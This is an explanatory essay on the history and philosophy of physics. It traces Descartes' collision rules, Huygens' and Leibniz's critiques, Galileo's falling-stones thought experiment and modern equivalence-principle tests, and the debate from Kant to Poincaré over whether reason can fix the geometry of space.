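Descartes knew that experience often seems to conflict with his rules. He explained that the rules apply to bodies that are perfectly hard and isolated from everything else, and that no bodies near us meet either condition. Air and other fluids always surround them and can greatly increase or reduce their motion.

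This kind of defence is reasonable, since we accept Galileo's law of falling bodies even though it is false of a feather in air. But a rule for ideal conditions should become more accurate as real conditions get closer to the ideal. A feather in a glass tube falls more like a stone as someone pumps out the air. Making billiard balls harder and the air thinner does not bring their behaviour any closer to rule 4.

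Descartes did not think that reason could settle everything. In Part VI of *Discourse on Method* (1637), he wrote that his principles were so simple and general that he could usually see several ways to deduce a particular effect from them. His greatest difficulty was finding out which was right, and the only method he knew was to look for experiments whose results would differ depending on the answer. He later compared the problem to two clocks that look alike and keep equally good time but have different mechanisms.

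Descartes would have agreed that a chemist needs experiments, but he thought reason could establish the laws of motion before any experiments. In letters printed in *The Philosophical Works of Leibnitz*, Leibniz called Descartes' rules of motion "for the most part false", and thought Descartes' physics would have been worth following if he had been "more attached to experiments".

### Huygens' boat

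Huygens' father knew Descartes, and Huygens at first admired him. *On Huygens' derivation of the laws of elastic collisions* (van Holten, 2025) reports that Huygens had most of his own theory of collisions in notes from 1652. The Royal Society heard his paper *De motu corporum ex mutuo impulsu* in January 1669, and the full treatise came out in 1703, after his death.

Huygens imagined a man in a boat that glides smoothly along a river. The man holds two equal balls on threads and swings them together so that each moves at speed 1 relative to the boat. Each ball must rebound with equal speed "in relation to the man carried along in the boat", just as it would on land (translation given in Norton, 2023, *Huygens' Boat*).

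Now suppose that the boat is moving to the right at speed 1. A friend on the bank sees the left-hand ball approach at speed 2. The other ball appears still to him because its motion to the left cancels the boat's motion to the right. After the collision, he sees the left-hand ball standing still and the other moving away at speed 2. So a ball that strikes an equal ball at rest stops and passes on all its speed. According to rule 6, the moving ball should have bounced back.

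Rules 4 and 5 also conflict when a collision is viewed from the boat. In the example of rule 4, the light ball moves and the heavy one is at rest, and they separate after the collision. To a man in a boat that keeps pace with the light ball, the light ball is at rest and the heavy one approaches it, so he should apply rule 5, under which the balls move off together instead of separating.

Descartes could have replied that the difference between rest and motion does not depend on the observer. He defined a body's motion as its transfer away from the bodies that touch it, so he could say that a ball moves only if it leaves the air around it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this definition does not make the rules work, because they depend on whether the two balls are approaching each other, and we cannot tell that just from knowing whether each ball is leaving its immediate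 neighbours.

For unequal balls, Huygens needed further assumptions. One was that if either ball merely reverses its velocity, the other does too. From this he derived that elastic balls always separate as fast as they approached. He then imagined that each ball had gained its speed by falling from some height before something turned it sideways, and that after the collision each ball turned upwards and rose as high as it could. According to Galileo's law of fall, the height is proportional to the square of the speed. Huygens assumed that the balls' common centre of gravity cannot rise above its starting height by itself. Because the whole motion could also run backwards, it cannot end lower either. It follows that

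m₁v₁² + m₂v₂²

is the same before and after the collision, where m stands for mass and v for speed.

Descartes' answer in rule 4 passes both tests when seen from the bank. The balls approach at speed 1 and separate at speed 1, and the total is 1 both before and after. But to someone in a boat that follows the light ball at half its speed, the balls each approach at 0.5, and the total is about 0.50. Afterwards both balls move backwards, at 1.5 and 0.5, and the total is about 2.50. The person in the boat could use this motion to raise the balls' centre of gravity to about five times its starting height, and by repeating the process could lift any weight without putting in any work. Unless the balls miss each other, the elastic answer is the only one that passes both tests from every boat.

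Huygens did not need to watch the collisions he predicted, but much of his argument came from experience. Galileo had already remarked that things move about inside a smoothly sailing ship just as they do when it is in harbour. Deriving this from the idea that all motion is relative would wrongly imply that passengers could not tell when the ship hit the quay. Experience was needed to show that the principle holds for steady motion and fails for jolts.

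Galileo had also measured how bodies fall, by rolling balls down slopes. The assumption about the centre of gravity was consistent with inventors' long failure to build a machine that lifts weights without being powered. Symmetry alone does not determine the outcome even when equal balls collide. It requires both balls to do the same thing, but they could either rebound or stop, as lumps of clay do.

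### Leibniz's principle of continuity

In 1687, Leibniz published a quicker way to refute Descartes. His principle of continuity states that if we can make the difference between two cases as small as we like, the difference between their results must also become as small as we like. Jorgensen (2009), in *The Principle of Continuity and Leibniz's Theory of Consciousness*, quotes Leibniz's claim that the principle can expose a bad theory "even before beginning an internal examination".

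Leibniz applied it to rules 1 and 2. Under rule 1, two equal balls that meet at equal speeds both bounce back. Under rule 2, if the left-hand ball is even slightly heavier, it continues at its old speed and only the other bounces back. So if the left-hand ball's mass falls from 1.01 to 1.0001 and then to exactly 1, while the other's stays at 1, its velocity after the collision should be 1, then 1, and then suddenly −1. The formulas for elastic collisions give about −0.990, −0.9999 and −1, with no jump.

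This argument requires no measurements and, unlike Huygens', does not use the example of a boat. But it depends on the principle of continuity, which a world could violate without contradiction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Philosophy of Physics*, Leibniz thought that God could have made a discontinuous world but preferred a continuous one because it is better.

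The principle is also hard to apply. Someone who trusted it might well have doubted, like the King of Siam, that water can freeze, since the change is abrupt. Leibniz could answer that the water loses heat gradually and the ice spreads gradually. But a follower of Descartes could similarly say that the two balls strain against each other for a moment before the heavier one pushes the other back. A sudden jump in a theory is a good reason to suspect it, but does not prove it false.

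### The dispute over living force

In 1686 Leibniz attacked the assumption behind all seven rules, that size times speed measures the force of a moving body. He compared a four-pound weight falling one metre with a one-pound weight falling four metres. He assumed that they gain equal force, since lifting four pounds one metre takes as much effort as lifting one pound four metres.

Galileo had found that the distance a body falls is proportional to the square of the time. So the one-pound weight, which falls four times as far, falls for twice as long and lands at twice the speed. If the four-pound weight lands at speed 1, then Descartes' measure gives 4 × 1 = 4 for the heavy weight and 1 × 2 = 2 for the light one, though their forces are equal. Mass times the square of speed gives 4 × 1² = 4 and 1 × 2² = 4. Leibniz called this quantity *vis viva*, or living force, and held that nature conserves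 it. It is twice what physicists now call kinetic energy.

If Descartes had been right, the heavy weight could have passed all its motion to the light one, which would then have had speed 4. By Galileo's law, the light weight could rise 16 metres at that speed, and on its way down it could raise the heavy weight 4 metres, although the heavy weight started at a height of only 1 metre. Leibniz rejected this result because he believed an effect must always equal its cause.

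The argument would fail if bodies fell differently, although it looks like pure reasoning. If a falling body's speed were proportional to the distance it had fallen, the light weight would land at speed 4, and size times speed would be equal for the two weights. Galileo's measurements therefore decide the matter. Even the assumption about lifting holds only because a pound weighs almost exactly the same four metres up as on the ground.

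Leibniz also had to explain collisions between soft bodies. When two equal lumps of clay meet head-on at speed 1 and stop, their living force falls from 2 to 0. He said that it passes into the small parts of the clay, where we do not see it. This was roughly right, but he had no measurements to support it. In the 1840s the English physicist James Joule measured how much heat a falling weight produces when it stirs water. His results gave people a reason to believe Leibniz's explanation that did not depend on Leibniz's view of causes.

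In 1722 the Dutch physicist Willem 's Gravesande tested living force by dropping brass balls of the same size but different weights into soft clay. When one ball weighed three times as much as another and he dropped the lighter from three times the height, they made equal dents. The lighter ball hit the clay about 1.73 times as fast. Mass times speed was therefore 3 for the heavy ball and 1.73 for the light one, while mass times the square of speed was 3 for both. 's Gravesande had previously favoured mass times speed, and these results changed his mind.

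Many of Newton's followers were unconvinced, because a faster ball also takes longer to stop. If the clay resists with a constant force, a ball moving twice as fast as another of the same mass sinks four times as far but takes only twice as long to stop. A moving body's force is therefore proportional to the square of its speed if measured by the distance over which it can overcome resistance, but to the speed itself if measured by the time. The two sides disagreed about which measure to use, so more experiments with clay would not have helped them agree.

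In his *Traité de dynamique* (1743), the French mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert called the dispute a quarrel about words. He was right about the word "force", and physicists now use both quantities. But the dispute also involved the factual claim that the total of mass times speed, regardless of direction, stays the same when balls collide. This claim is false, since the total rises from 1 to about 1.01 in the collision with the ball one per cent heavier. The total stays at 1 only if motion to the left counts as negative, and physicists call this signed total momentum.

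### Are the laws of mechanics necessary?

Leibniz had also once tried to derive the laws of motion from the idea of matter. In a work of 1671, he argued that a pebble striking a boulder at rest should carry the boulder along at the pebble's own speed. Descartes had concluded that the pebble could never move the boulder, however fast the pebble went. Both men started from matter without weight or springiness and reasoned carefully, but they reached opposite answers.

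Leibniz knew that pebbles do not carry boulders along, and at first he attributed this to the particular way in which bodies are put together. Later he argued that pebbles would carry boulders along if matter were nothing but extension, so there must be something more to matter, which he called force. He was arguing from observation to metaphysics, whereas Descartes had argued in the opposite direction. Leibniz also came to think that the laws of motion are contingent and that God chose them for their wisdom.

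In the 1750s the Berlin Academy offered a prize for the best essay on whether the laws of mechanics are necessary or contingent. D'Alembert answered the question in the 1758 edition of the *Traité*. He asked which laws matter would obey if left to itself, and set aside whether God could have made bodies move differently, since a being who can move bodies at will can obviously make them do anything. He thought reason could derive these laws from the mere existence of matter and motion, and that experience shows real bodies obeying them. He concluded that the laws we observe are necessary.

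D'Alembert limited the role of experience to checking that nothing interferes with matter in our world. But his proofs have gaps that only experience can fill. For example, he argued that a body left to itself keeps its velocity because nothing gives it a reason to change. This argument raises the same difficulty as Descartes' did, which is how to decide what counts as a change.

D'Alembert also disagreed with Descartes about the collision in rule 1, in which two equal, perfectly hard bodies meet at equal speeds. Descartes thought that both bounce back. D'Alembert thought that both stop, because their motions balance and a perfectly hard body has no spring to throw it back. Both results are symmetrical, and neither involves a contradiction. Billiard balls come close to bouncing as Descartes expected, and lumps of clay stop as d'Alembert expected.

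## Galileo's falling stones: a thought experiment tested

Neither Descartes nor d'Alembert could show that the other's account of collisions contradicted itself, but Galileo believed he had found a contradiction in Aristotle's account of how bodies fall. In *Two New Sciences* (1638), he offered to prove "without further experiment" that a heavy stone falls no faster than a light one. Some philosophers think his argument also proves that all bodies fall at the same rate. If they are right, a person who had never dropped anything could discover a law of nature by imagining two stones tied together.

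Galileo's falling stones are probably the most famous thought experiment in physics. A thought experiment is an imagined situation used to draw a conclusion about the real world.

### Speeds eight and four

Galileo wrote the book as a conversation. Salviati speaks for Galileo, Simplicio defends Aristotle, and their friend Sagredo asks questions. According to Simplicio, Aristotle held that bodies fall through the same medium at speeds proportional to their weights, so a ten-pound stone would fall ten times as fast as a one-pound stone.

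Salviati imagines a large stone that falls with speed eight and a small one that falls with speed four. If someone ties them together, the small stone should slow the large one and the large one should speed up the small one, so the pair should fall at less than eight. But the pair is heavier than the large stone alone, so by Aristotle's rule that speed is proportional to weight, it should fall faster than eight, at twelve, which contradicts the first prediction.

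Salviati infers that Aristotle's rule is false and that large and small bodies fall at the same speed, provided they are made of the same material. Many later writers leave out this restriction and credit the argument with showing that lead and cork would fall together in a vacuum.

Refuting Aristotle's rule that bodies fall at speeds proportional to their weight did not require a thought experiment. Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2007), in *On poor and not so poor thought experiments*, point out that if a lead ball takes 5 seconds to fall from a tower, the rule gives 50 seconds for a ball a tenth as heavy. By 1605 the Flemish engineer Simon Stevin had dropped two such balls thirty feet onto a plank and heard what seemed to be a single thud.

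In Galileo's book, Sagredo claims that a cannonball dropped from 200 cubits (roughly 100 metres) lands less than a hand's span ahead of a half-pound musket ball. He must be exaggerating, because air resistance would leave the musket ball several metres behind. But by Aristotle's rule, the musket ball would have fallen only one cubit when a hundred-pound cannonball reached the ground.

### How an Aristotelian could reply

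Aristotle's rule leads to a contradiction only when combined with the assumption that joined bodies fall at a speed between their separate speeds. Schrenk (2004), in *Galileo vs. Aristotle on Free Falling Bodies*, argues that an Aristotelian could reject that assumption. If the stones really become one body, it has a natural speed of twelve, and no slower body holds it back. If they remain two bodies, the small one slows the large one, but no single body has the combined weight. Schrenk compares this with tipping a large and a small portion of ice cream into one bowl. The large portion is better than the small one, and the combined portion is better still, rather than somewhere in between.

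The Aristotelian then has to say when two bodies become one. Schrenk discusses an example from the British philosopher Simon Blackburn, in which someone gradually thins the bar of a falling dumbbell until it breaks. With our numbers, the dumbbell would fall at a speed of twelve as long as a thread of metal held it together, and its ends would fall at eight and four as soon as the thread broke. Blackburn finds this incredible, and it would also violate Leibniz's principle of continuity. Schrenk agrees that such a sudden change of speed does not happen, but he thinks we know this from experience, since the change involves no contradiction.

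In air, the assumption about joined bodies is sometimes false. A body that falls far enough reaches a terminal speed, at which air resistance balances its weight and it stops accelerating. El Skaf (2018), in *The Function and Limit of Galileo's Falling Bodies Thought Experiment*, cites an example from Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2004). Two lead balls tied side by side have a terminal speed between those of the separate balls, but a single ball cast from the same lead falls faster than either original ball.

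We can estimate the difference for two equal balls. Air resistance on a fast ball is roughly proportional to its cross-section times the square of its speed. The new ball has twice the weight of an old one but only about 1.59 times the cross-section, so its terminal speed is greater by a factor of

√(2 / 1.59) ≈ 1.12,

or 12 per cent.

So whether joined bodies fall at an intermediate speed depends on the circumstances and on how they are joined. The assumption that they do is very plausible for tied stones, but perhaps only because we have all handled stones and string. Galileo had once supported it with an everyday example. In *De Motu*, an unpublished work from about 1590, he wrote that a piece of wood tied to an inflated bladder obviously falls more slowly than the wood alone.

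### Brown, Norton and Gendler

The philosopher James Robert Brown, in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, accepts that Galileo's thought experiment refuted Aristotle and thinks it also established that all bodies fall alike. Brown calls this a priori knowledge of nature because nobody makes new observations in moving from Aristotle's theory to Galileo's, and because Galileo's law is not a truth of logic, since the speed of falling bodies could have depended on their colour. If red things fell faster than blue ones, Galileo's argument could not refute this, because sticking two red things together does not make a redder thing.

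To explain how such knowledge is possible, Brown borrows from the logician Kurt Gödel, who held that mathematicians perceive abstract objects in something like the way we see trees. Brown suggests that we can perceive some laws of nature in a similar way, though we can be mistaken. Like rationalists about mathematics, he must explain why such perception should be reliable.

Brown also generalises the argument. Weight is additive, since two bodies of 50 kilograms make one of 100, but temperature is not, since two bodies at 50 degrees do not make one at 100. Galileo's argument works against any rule that makes speed increase with an additive property alone, such as weight, volume or height. This is correct if we grant the assumption about joined bodies, and it is a lot to learn by reasoning alone. But Brown's example of colour counts against his larger claim. Galileo's argument does not rule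 out a world in which red things fall faster, so we need another reason to believe that we do not live in one, and the obvious candidate is that we have seen red and blue things fall.

John Norton replies in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism* that thought experiments are disguised arguments. He argues that pure thought can only transform what we already know, so a conclusion about nature needs at least one premise about nature, even if nobody states it. In *On Thought Experiments* (2004), he calls thought experiments "merely picturesque argumentation".

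One of Norton's reasons is that thought experiments can support opposite conclusions. In one example, a helicopter rotor pushes a mass *m* of air downwards every second at speed *v*, which gives a lift of *mv*. If we double its radius and halve its rate of turning, the rotor sweeps four times the area and moves the air at half the speed, so it pushes down 2*m* of air per second at *v*/2, and the lift is still *mv*. If we repeat this for ever, we seem to end with an infinite rotor that does not turn but still lifts. But a rotor that does not turn gives no lift, and doubling its size for ever does not change that. On Norton's account, we should look for a false premise or a bad inference in at least one of the two arguments. The first argument depends on the assumption that whatever is true at every step is also true at the end of an endless series, which is not always so.

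Norton treats empiricism as the default because most philosophers of science accept it, and he does not try to prove that all knowledge of nature comes from experience. A rationalist could therefore agree that Galileo's thought experiment is an argument and still say that one of its premises comes from reason. They would then have to discuss particular premises, such as the one about tied stones.

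The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* places Brown and Norton at opposite extremes. Tamar Gendler's *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment* (1998) takes a position between them. She argues that reasoning about particular imagined things can justify a conclusion that a plain argument from the same information would not. Someone who reads Galileo's premises as a list might well adopt the Aristotelian's way out, but picturing the two stones and the cord makes a person more likely to find it absurd that their speed should depend on whether they count as one body.

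Gendler is probably right that the picture helps, but it need not give us a priori knowledge. The Austrian physicist Ernst Mach thought we pick up much "instinctive knowledge" from experience without putting it into words, and that thought experiments make us aware of it. Gendler also claims less for Galileo's thought experiment than Brown does. According to El Skaf, she thinks it shows only that a body's natural speed is independent of its weight.

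### The missing premise

Schrenk points out that Aristotle's rule that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones could be false because light bodies fall faster. Galileo's argument, with "faster" and "slower" exchanged, rules that out too. But bodies might still fall at different rates for some reason other than weight. To conclude that all bodies fall alike, we need the premise that the rate of fall depends on weight alone.

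If a body's falling speed depends only on its weight, it is easy to prove that all bodies fall equally fast. In 1553, the Italian mathematician Giovanni Battista Benedetti had already imagined two equal bricks falling, first separately and then joined. If each weighs one pound, they fall equally fast, so tying them together changes nothing, and a two-pound body falls as fast as a one-pound body. Adding more bricks extends the result to a hundred pounds. If only weight matters, a hundred pounds of feathers must fall at that speed too.

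In 1996 Norton called the step to this conclusion "a clumsy fudge or a stumble", because it relies on a premise that Galileo did not state and that is often false. Peijnenburg and Atkinson consider the thought experiment one of the best when it is used to refute Aristotle, but they agree with Norton's objection and think it has "a serious flaw" as a proof that all bodies fall equally fast.

Galileo's early work shows how much the thought experiment's result depends on its premise. In *De Motu*, he used almost the same thought experiment against Aristotle, then concluded that bodies in a vacuum fall at speeds proportional to their densities, so gold would fall faster than silver. El Skaf explains why the tied stones cannot refute this theory. If a body of density 8 falls at speed 8 and one of equal size and density 6 falls at speed 6, the two together have density 7 and should fall at speed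 7. This involves no contradiction, even though the theory is false.

Charged bodies provide a case in which the corresponding conclusion about equal acceleration is false. In an electric field, a body's acceleration is proportional to its charge divided by its mass, where mass measures how hard the body is to accelerate. Take two balls of mass 1, with charges of 8 and 4, and ignore gravity. In suitable units they accelerate at 8 and 4. Tied together, they have a charge of 12 and a mass of 2, so they accelerate at

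(8 + 4) / (1 + 1) = 6.

The balls also repel each other, but with equal and opposite forces, so this does not affect the motion of the pair as a whole. The faster ball drags the slower one along, as Salviati said of the stones. But there is no contradiction, and the balls accelerate at different rates when separate.

Galileo's argument would refute the claim that acceleration depends on charge alone, because the pair would then have to accelerate at 12. It does not refute a rule that uses the ratio of charge to mass. The argument also works for copies of the same ball, since a hundred balls of charge 8 and mass 1 tied together accelerate at 8, just as one does alone. So it matters that Galileo restricted his conclusion to bodies of one material.

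For falling bodies in a vacuum, the corresponding ratio is weight to mass. Galileo's thought experiment cannot rule out that gold has slightly more weight for its mass than copper. If gold did, a gold ball would fall slightly faster than a copper one, and the two tied together would fall at a speed in between.

Bodies falling through air can have different terminal speeds, and some obey Aristotle's rule that speed is proportional to weight. For specks of dust, air resistance is proportional to size times speed. If two specks are the same size and one is twice as heavy, the heavier one settles through still air twice as fast. Tying them together leads to no contradiction, because the pair weighs more but also meets more resistance.

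### Galileo's evidence for equal fall

Galileo relied on comparing how materials behave in different media, not on the tied stones, to show that they would all fall alike in a vacuum. In *Two New Sciences*, Salviati says this comparison led him to the conclusion. Gold sinks in mercury while lead floats, but in air a gold ball would beat a copper one by less than four finger-breadths in a fall of 100 cubits. Since the differences shrink as the medium gets thinner, Salviati extrapolates that it is "highly probable" they would vanish in a vacuum.

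This did not settle the matter, because the differences might shrink without reaching zero. Salviati therefore adds another argument. He says that a light body trails a heavy one by less than a tenth of the distance after a fall of one cubit, but by nine-tenths after a hundred cubits. The densities of the bodies do not change as they fall, so if density caused the difference, the ratio of their distances should stay the same. Salviati instead argues that air resistance increases with speed and affects the light body more.

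Galileo also compared pendulums with bobs of different materials. Each swing is a small fall, so any difference between the bobs adds up over many swings until it becomes visible.

### Measuring equal fall

Simplicio says he will never believe that a lock of wool and a bit of lead would fall together in a vacuum. In 1971 the astronaut David Scott dropped a hammer and a feather on the Moon, which has almost no air, and they landed together. But a person watching two objects land would miss a difference in acceleration of one part in a thousand. Newton had already ruled out a difference of about that size using pendulums containing gold, lead, wood, wheat and other materials.

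The Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös did far better with a balance. The Earth's gravity pulls a hanging weight towards the ground, while the Earth's rotation tends to throw it outwards from the axis. In Hungary this makes a plumb line hang about a tenth of a degree away from the direction of gravity alone. The outward throw depends on the weight's mass. If gravity pulled harder on a kilogram of one material than on a kilogram of another, plumb lines with weights made of the two materials would point in slightly different directions.

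Eötvös attached different materials to the two ends of a lightweight rod and hung the rod from a fine wire. If the materials differed in their ratio of gravitational to inertial mass, the wire would twist one way, and then the other way when he turned the apparatus around. By 1909 he and his colleagues had found no difference as large as one part in a hundred million.

In 1986 the American physicist Ephraim Fischbach and colleagues reanalysed these measurements and suggested that they contained signs of a weak "fifth force", which would make materials fall at slightly different rates. Brown invites his readers to try Galileo's argument on this proposal. The argument does not work, because the proposed difference depended on the number of protons and neutrons in a body divided by its mass. When two bodies are joined, the combined ratio lies between their separate ratios, as density does. Other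 physicists had to look for the force with more sensitive instruments, and did not find it.

The most precise test so far comes from the French satellite MICROSCOPE, launched in 2016. A satellite is always falling around the Earth, so it allows a much longer fall than any tower. MICROSCOPE carried two hollow cylinders, one inside the other, made of titanium and platinum alloys. Electrical forces kept them in place, and the team measured whether one needed a slightly different push from the other to stay on the same path. In 2022 the team published its final result for the difference between the two accelerations, as a fraction of their average:

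(−1.5 ± 2.3 ± 1.5) × 10⁻¹⁵.

The first error is statistical, and the second covers systematic effects such as changes in temperature. The result is consistent with zero. A difference of one part in 10¹⁵ would put one cylinder a thousandth of a millimetre ahead of the other after a fall of a million kilometres.

Physicists still test equal fall because no measurement can show that the difference is exactly zero, and even a tiny one would matter. Equal fall, known as the equivalence principle, is a premise of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Some attempts to combine gravity with quantum theory predict extra fields that pull slightly harder on some materials than on others. A difference of one part in 10¹⁷ would have been far too small for MICROSCOPE to detect, but physicists have proposed a successor that could look for it.

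## The geometry of space: what a proof leaves open

General relativity, which takes equal fall as a premise, contradicts what was once the best example of reason discovering a fact about the world. For two thousand years, most educated people thought they could know without measurement that Euclid's geometry described the space around them. The question is whether a proof can establish the shape of space.

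### Kant's argument

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant compared how a philosopher and a geometer would look for the sum of the angles in a triangle. The philosopher can analyse the concepts of a straight line, an angle and the number three for as long as he likes and will learn nothing new. The geometer draws a parallel line, as in Locke's proof, and sees that the angles add up to two right angles. Because the geometer had to draw something, on paper or in imagination, Kant concluded that the theorem does not follow from the concepts alone and is therefore synthetic. He thought it was also a priori because it holds necessarily for every triangle, which no number of measured triangles could show.

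Kant had to explain why we can learn anything about fields and planets from lines drawn in imagination. He answered that space is the form of our outer perception, the way our minds arrange whatever we perceive outside ourselves. A common comparison is with a man who can never take off his green glasses. If he knows about the glasses, he can predict that whatever he sees next will look green. Kant thought we can similarly know that everything we perceive will fit Euclid's geometry, because we could not perceive it in any other way. This would explain why intuition is reliable in geometry, but only for things as they appear to us. Kant held that we cannot know whether things in themselves are in space at all.

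Newton's physics made this plausible. The proofs in his *Principia* use Euclid's geometry, and the predictions worked. In 1758 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut and two colleagues calculated that Halley's comet would pass closest to the Sun in mid-April 1759. It did so on 13 March, about a month early after a journey of 76 years, and nobody attributed the error to Euclid's geometry. Newton's inverse-square law of gravity also fits Euclidean space. The area of a sphere in that space is proportional to the square of its radius, so an influence that spreads evenly from a point weakens with the square of the distance.

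Kant was less sure about space early in his career. In his first book, on the dispute over living force, he suggested that space has three dimensions because gravity follows an inverse-square law, and that God could have chosen a different law, which would have produced a different kind of space.

### More than one parallel

The proof about triangles assumes that exactly one line through a given point is parallel to a given line. Euclid's fifth postulate is equivalent to this assumption. It is less obvious than his other assumptions, because parallel lines must never meet however far we extend them, and nobody can look that far. Mathematicians spent centuries trying to derive it from the others. In 1733 the Italian priest Girolamo Saccheri assumed that it was false and looked for a contradiction. He derived many strange theorems but no genuine contradiction, and rejected the theorems as repugnant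 to the nature of a straight line.

Nikolai Lobachevsky in Russia (1829) and János Bolyai in Hungary (1832) independently accepted such theorems as a new geometry. In it, a line has many parallels through any point not on it, and the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. In 1868 the Italian mathematician Eugenio Beltrami showed that this geometry is consistent if Euclid's is. We can see roughly how by drawing a circle on paper, ignoring everything outside it, and using the word "line" for any chord of the circle. Given a chord and a point not on it, many other chords pass through the point without meeting the first. With suitable definitions of distance and angle, under which the edge of the circle is infinitely far away, Euclid's other axioms all hold. Any contradiction in Lobachevsky's geometry would therefore also be a contradiction in Euclid's.

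In a lecture of 1854, the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann allowed the curvature of space to vary from place to place. The surface of a sphere is the easiest example of positive curvature. Its straightest lines are great circles, such as the equator and the meridians. Suppose someone walks from the North Pole down to the equator, turns through a right angle, goes a quarter of the way round the Earth, turns through another right angle and walks back to the pole. Her path is a triangle with three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees. The general rule, with angles in radians (π radians are 180 degrees), is

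angle sum − π = area / R²,

where R is the radius of the sphere. Her triangle covers an eighth of the sphere, so its area is 4πR²/8 = πR²/2. Dividing by R² gives π/2, or 90 degrees, which is exactly the excess. For a triangle the size of a football pitch, the excess is less than a ten-thousandth of an arcsecond, and an arcsecond is only 1/3600 of a degree. People who measured nothing but fields would never suspect that the Earth is round.

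The German mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss showed in 1827 that the walker could work out the sphere's curvature from measurements made within its surface. Riemann extended this to three-dimensional space, which need not sit inside anything. These results count against an objection a follower of Kant might make, that the walker's path is really curved because the sphere sits in ordinary space.

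The new geometries do not by themselves refute Kant. He was right that logic does not force us to accept Euclid's geometry. He had said that the concept of a figure enclosed by two straight lines contains no contradiction, which is part of what he meant by calling geometry synthetic. But he then needed another reason to single out Euclid's geometry from the other consistent ones, and he relied on our being unable to perceive or picture space in any other way. In the 1870s the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that we can picture it in other ways. He described what a visitor to Lobachevsky's space would see, and compared the effect to wearing spectacles.

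### Gauss's mountains

By 1817 Gauss had privately concluded that geometry belongs with mechanics rather than arithmetic, because nobody could prove that Euclid's version must be true. According to a popular story, he later tested Euclid's geometry by measuring a triangle between three German mountains, the Hohenhagen, the Brocken and the Inselsberg, with sides of about 69, 85 and 107 kilometres.

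He did measure the triangle, but for a survey of the Kingdom of Hanover. The historian Arthur Miller argued in 1972 that the experiment on space is a myth. Surveyors measure horizontal angles, and "horizontal" points in a slightly different direction on each mountain, so Gauss's triangle in effect lay on the curved surface of the Earth. Its area is about 2,930 square kilometres, which gives an expected excess of

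2,930 / 6,371² ≈ 0.000072 radians ≈ 15 arcseconds.

Gauss's angles came within about 0.7 arcseconds of the expected total. A friend reported that Gauss mentioned this agreement in conversation, so Gauss may afterwards have regarded it as a check on Euclid's geometry. But the check was very weak, because his error was tens of millions of times larger than the effect of the Earth's gravity. According to general relativity, that gravity changes the sum of the angles in such a triangle by something like a hundred-millionth of an arcsecond.

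Lobachevsky had the better idea of using the stars. In his geometry, even an extremely distant star would seem to shift a little as the Earth goes round the Sun, so the smallest shift astronomers observe limits how curved space can be. In 1900 the German astronomer Karl Schwarzschild calculated from such measurements that if space follows Lobachevsky's geometry, its radius of curvature is at least about four million times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

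### The eclipse and the curvature of the universe

According to general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, matter curves space and time. A ray of light that grazes the Sun should therefore bend by

4GM / (c²R) ≈ 0.0000085 radians ≈ 1.75 arcseconds,

where G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Sun's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. If we treat light as a stream of particles that fall towards the Sun as Newton's law requires, we get half as much, or 0.87 arcseconds. In the usual way of dividing up the calculation, the other half comes from the curvature of space near the Sun. Measuring the deflection is therefore, in part, a test of Euclid.

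During the eclipse of 29 May 1919, the British astronomer Arthur Eddington photographed stars near the Sun from the island of Príncipe, off West Africa, while colleagues did the same at Sobral in Brazil. They compared the stars' positions with those in photographs taken when the Sun was elsewhere. The better Sobral telescope gave a deflection of 1.98 ± 0.12 arcseconds, and Príncipe gave 1.61 ± 0.30. A second telescope at Sobral gave 0.93, close to the Newtonian value, but its images were out of focus and the team set them aside. Some later critics found this suspicious. In 1979, however, staff at the Royal Greenwich Observatory remeasured the plates by machine and got 1.55 ± 0.34 from the second telescope. Radio astronomers have since confirmed Einstein's figure to about one part in ten thousand.

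Space could still be Euclidean on average, even if it is curved near the Sun. Cosmologists test this with a much larger triangle than Gauss's. Sound waves travelled through the hot gas of the early universe and left patches in the oldest light we can see. Physicists can calculate the size of these patches, and from that how wide they should look from here: about one degree if space is flat, and wider if it is positively curved. The European Planck satellite team combined its final data with galaxy surveys and found a curvature parameter of 0.0007 ± 0.0019, where zero means flat. If space is curved at all, its radius of curvature is probably more than 200 billion light years, over four times the distance to the edge of the visible universe.

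So Kant may have been nearly right about the average shape of space. But cosmologists learned this from satellite measurements, and the result depends on their theory of the early universe. Some have argued that Planck's data, when analysed without the galaxy surveys, favour a slightly closed space.

### "Geometry and Experience"

In "Geometry and Experience", a 1921 lecture in Berlin, Einstein distinguished two subjects that people call geometry. One is a formal system, in which "point" and "line" stand for anything that satisfies the axioms. The German mathematician David Hilbert reportedly said that we could talk about tables, chairs and beer mugs instead. The theorems are certain because they claim only that their conclusions follow from the axioms.

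The other, which Einstein called practical geometry, adds a claim about objects, for example that solid rods fit together as Euclid's axioms require, or that light travels along his straight lines. The sum of the angles in a triangle then becomes a prediction that someone could measure and find wrong. Einstein said of the propositions of mathematics that "as far as they are certain, they do not refer to reality".

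This helps to explain why people were so sure of Euclid. They had proofs that were certain and measurements that agreed with them, so it was easy to think the measurements were unnecessary. If we define "straight" by Euclid's axioms, the theorem about triangles is certain, but we do not know whether anything in the world is straight. If we define it as the path of a light ray, the theorem might be false. Locke had noticed the same ambiguity in "all gold is malleable".

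Kant would have objected that his geometry is neither of these, because the geometer needs intuition to construct the proof. This was a good argument in his day, since the available logic was too weak to derive Euclid's theorems without diagrams. By 1900 Hilbert had shown how to derive them from explicit axioms.

### What might be left of Kant

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré thought that geometry was a convention, rather than a priori knowledge or an empirical discovery. In *Science and Hypothesis* (1902), he imagined people living inside a large sphere whose temperature falls from the centre to absolute zero at the edge. Everything in it shrinks equally as it cools. As someone walks towards the edge, she and her steps get smaller, so she never arrives and thinks her world is infinite. If light also bends in a suitable way, she will find that the angles of a triangle add up to less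 than 180 degrees and adopt Lobachevsky's geometry. We could say instead that her space is Euclidean and her rulers shrink. No measurement inside the sphere can decide between these descriptions. Poincaré concluded that choosing a geometry is like choosing between metres and feet, and he expected physicists always to keep Euclid's because it is the simplest.

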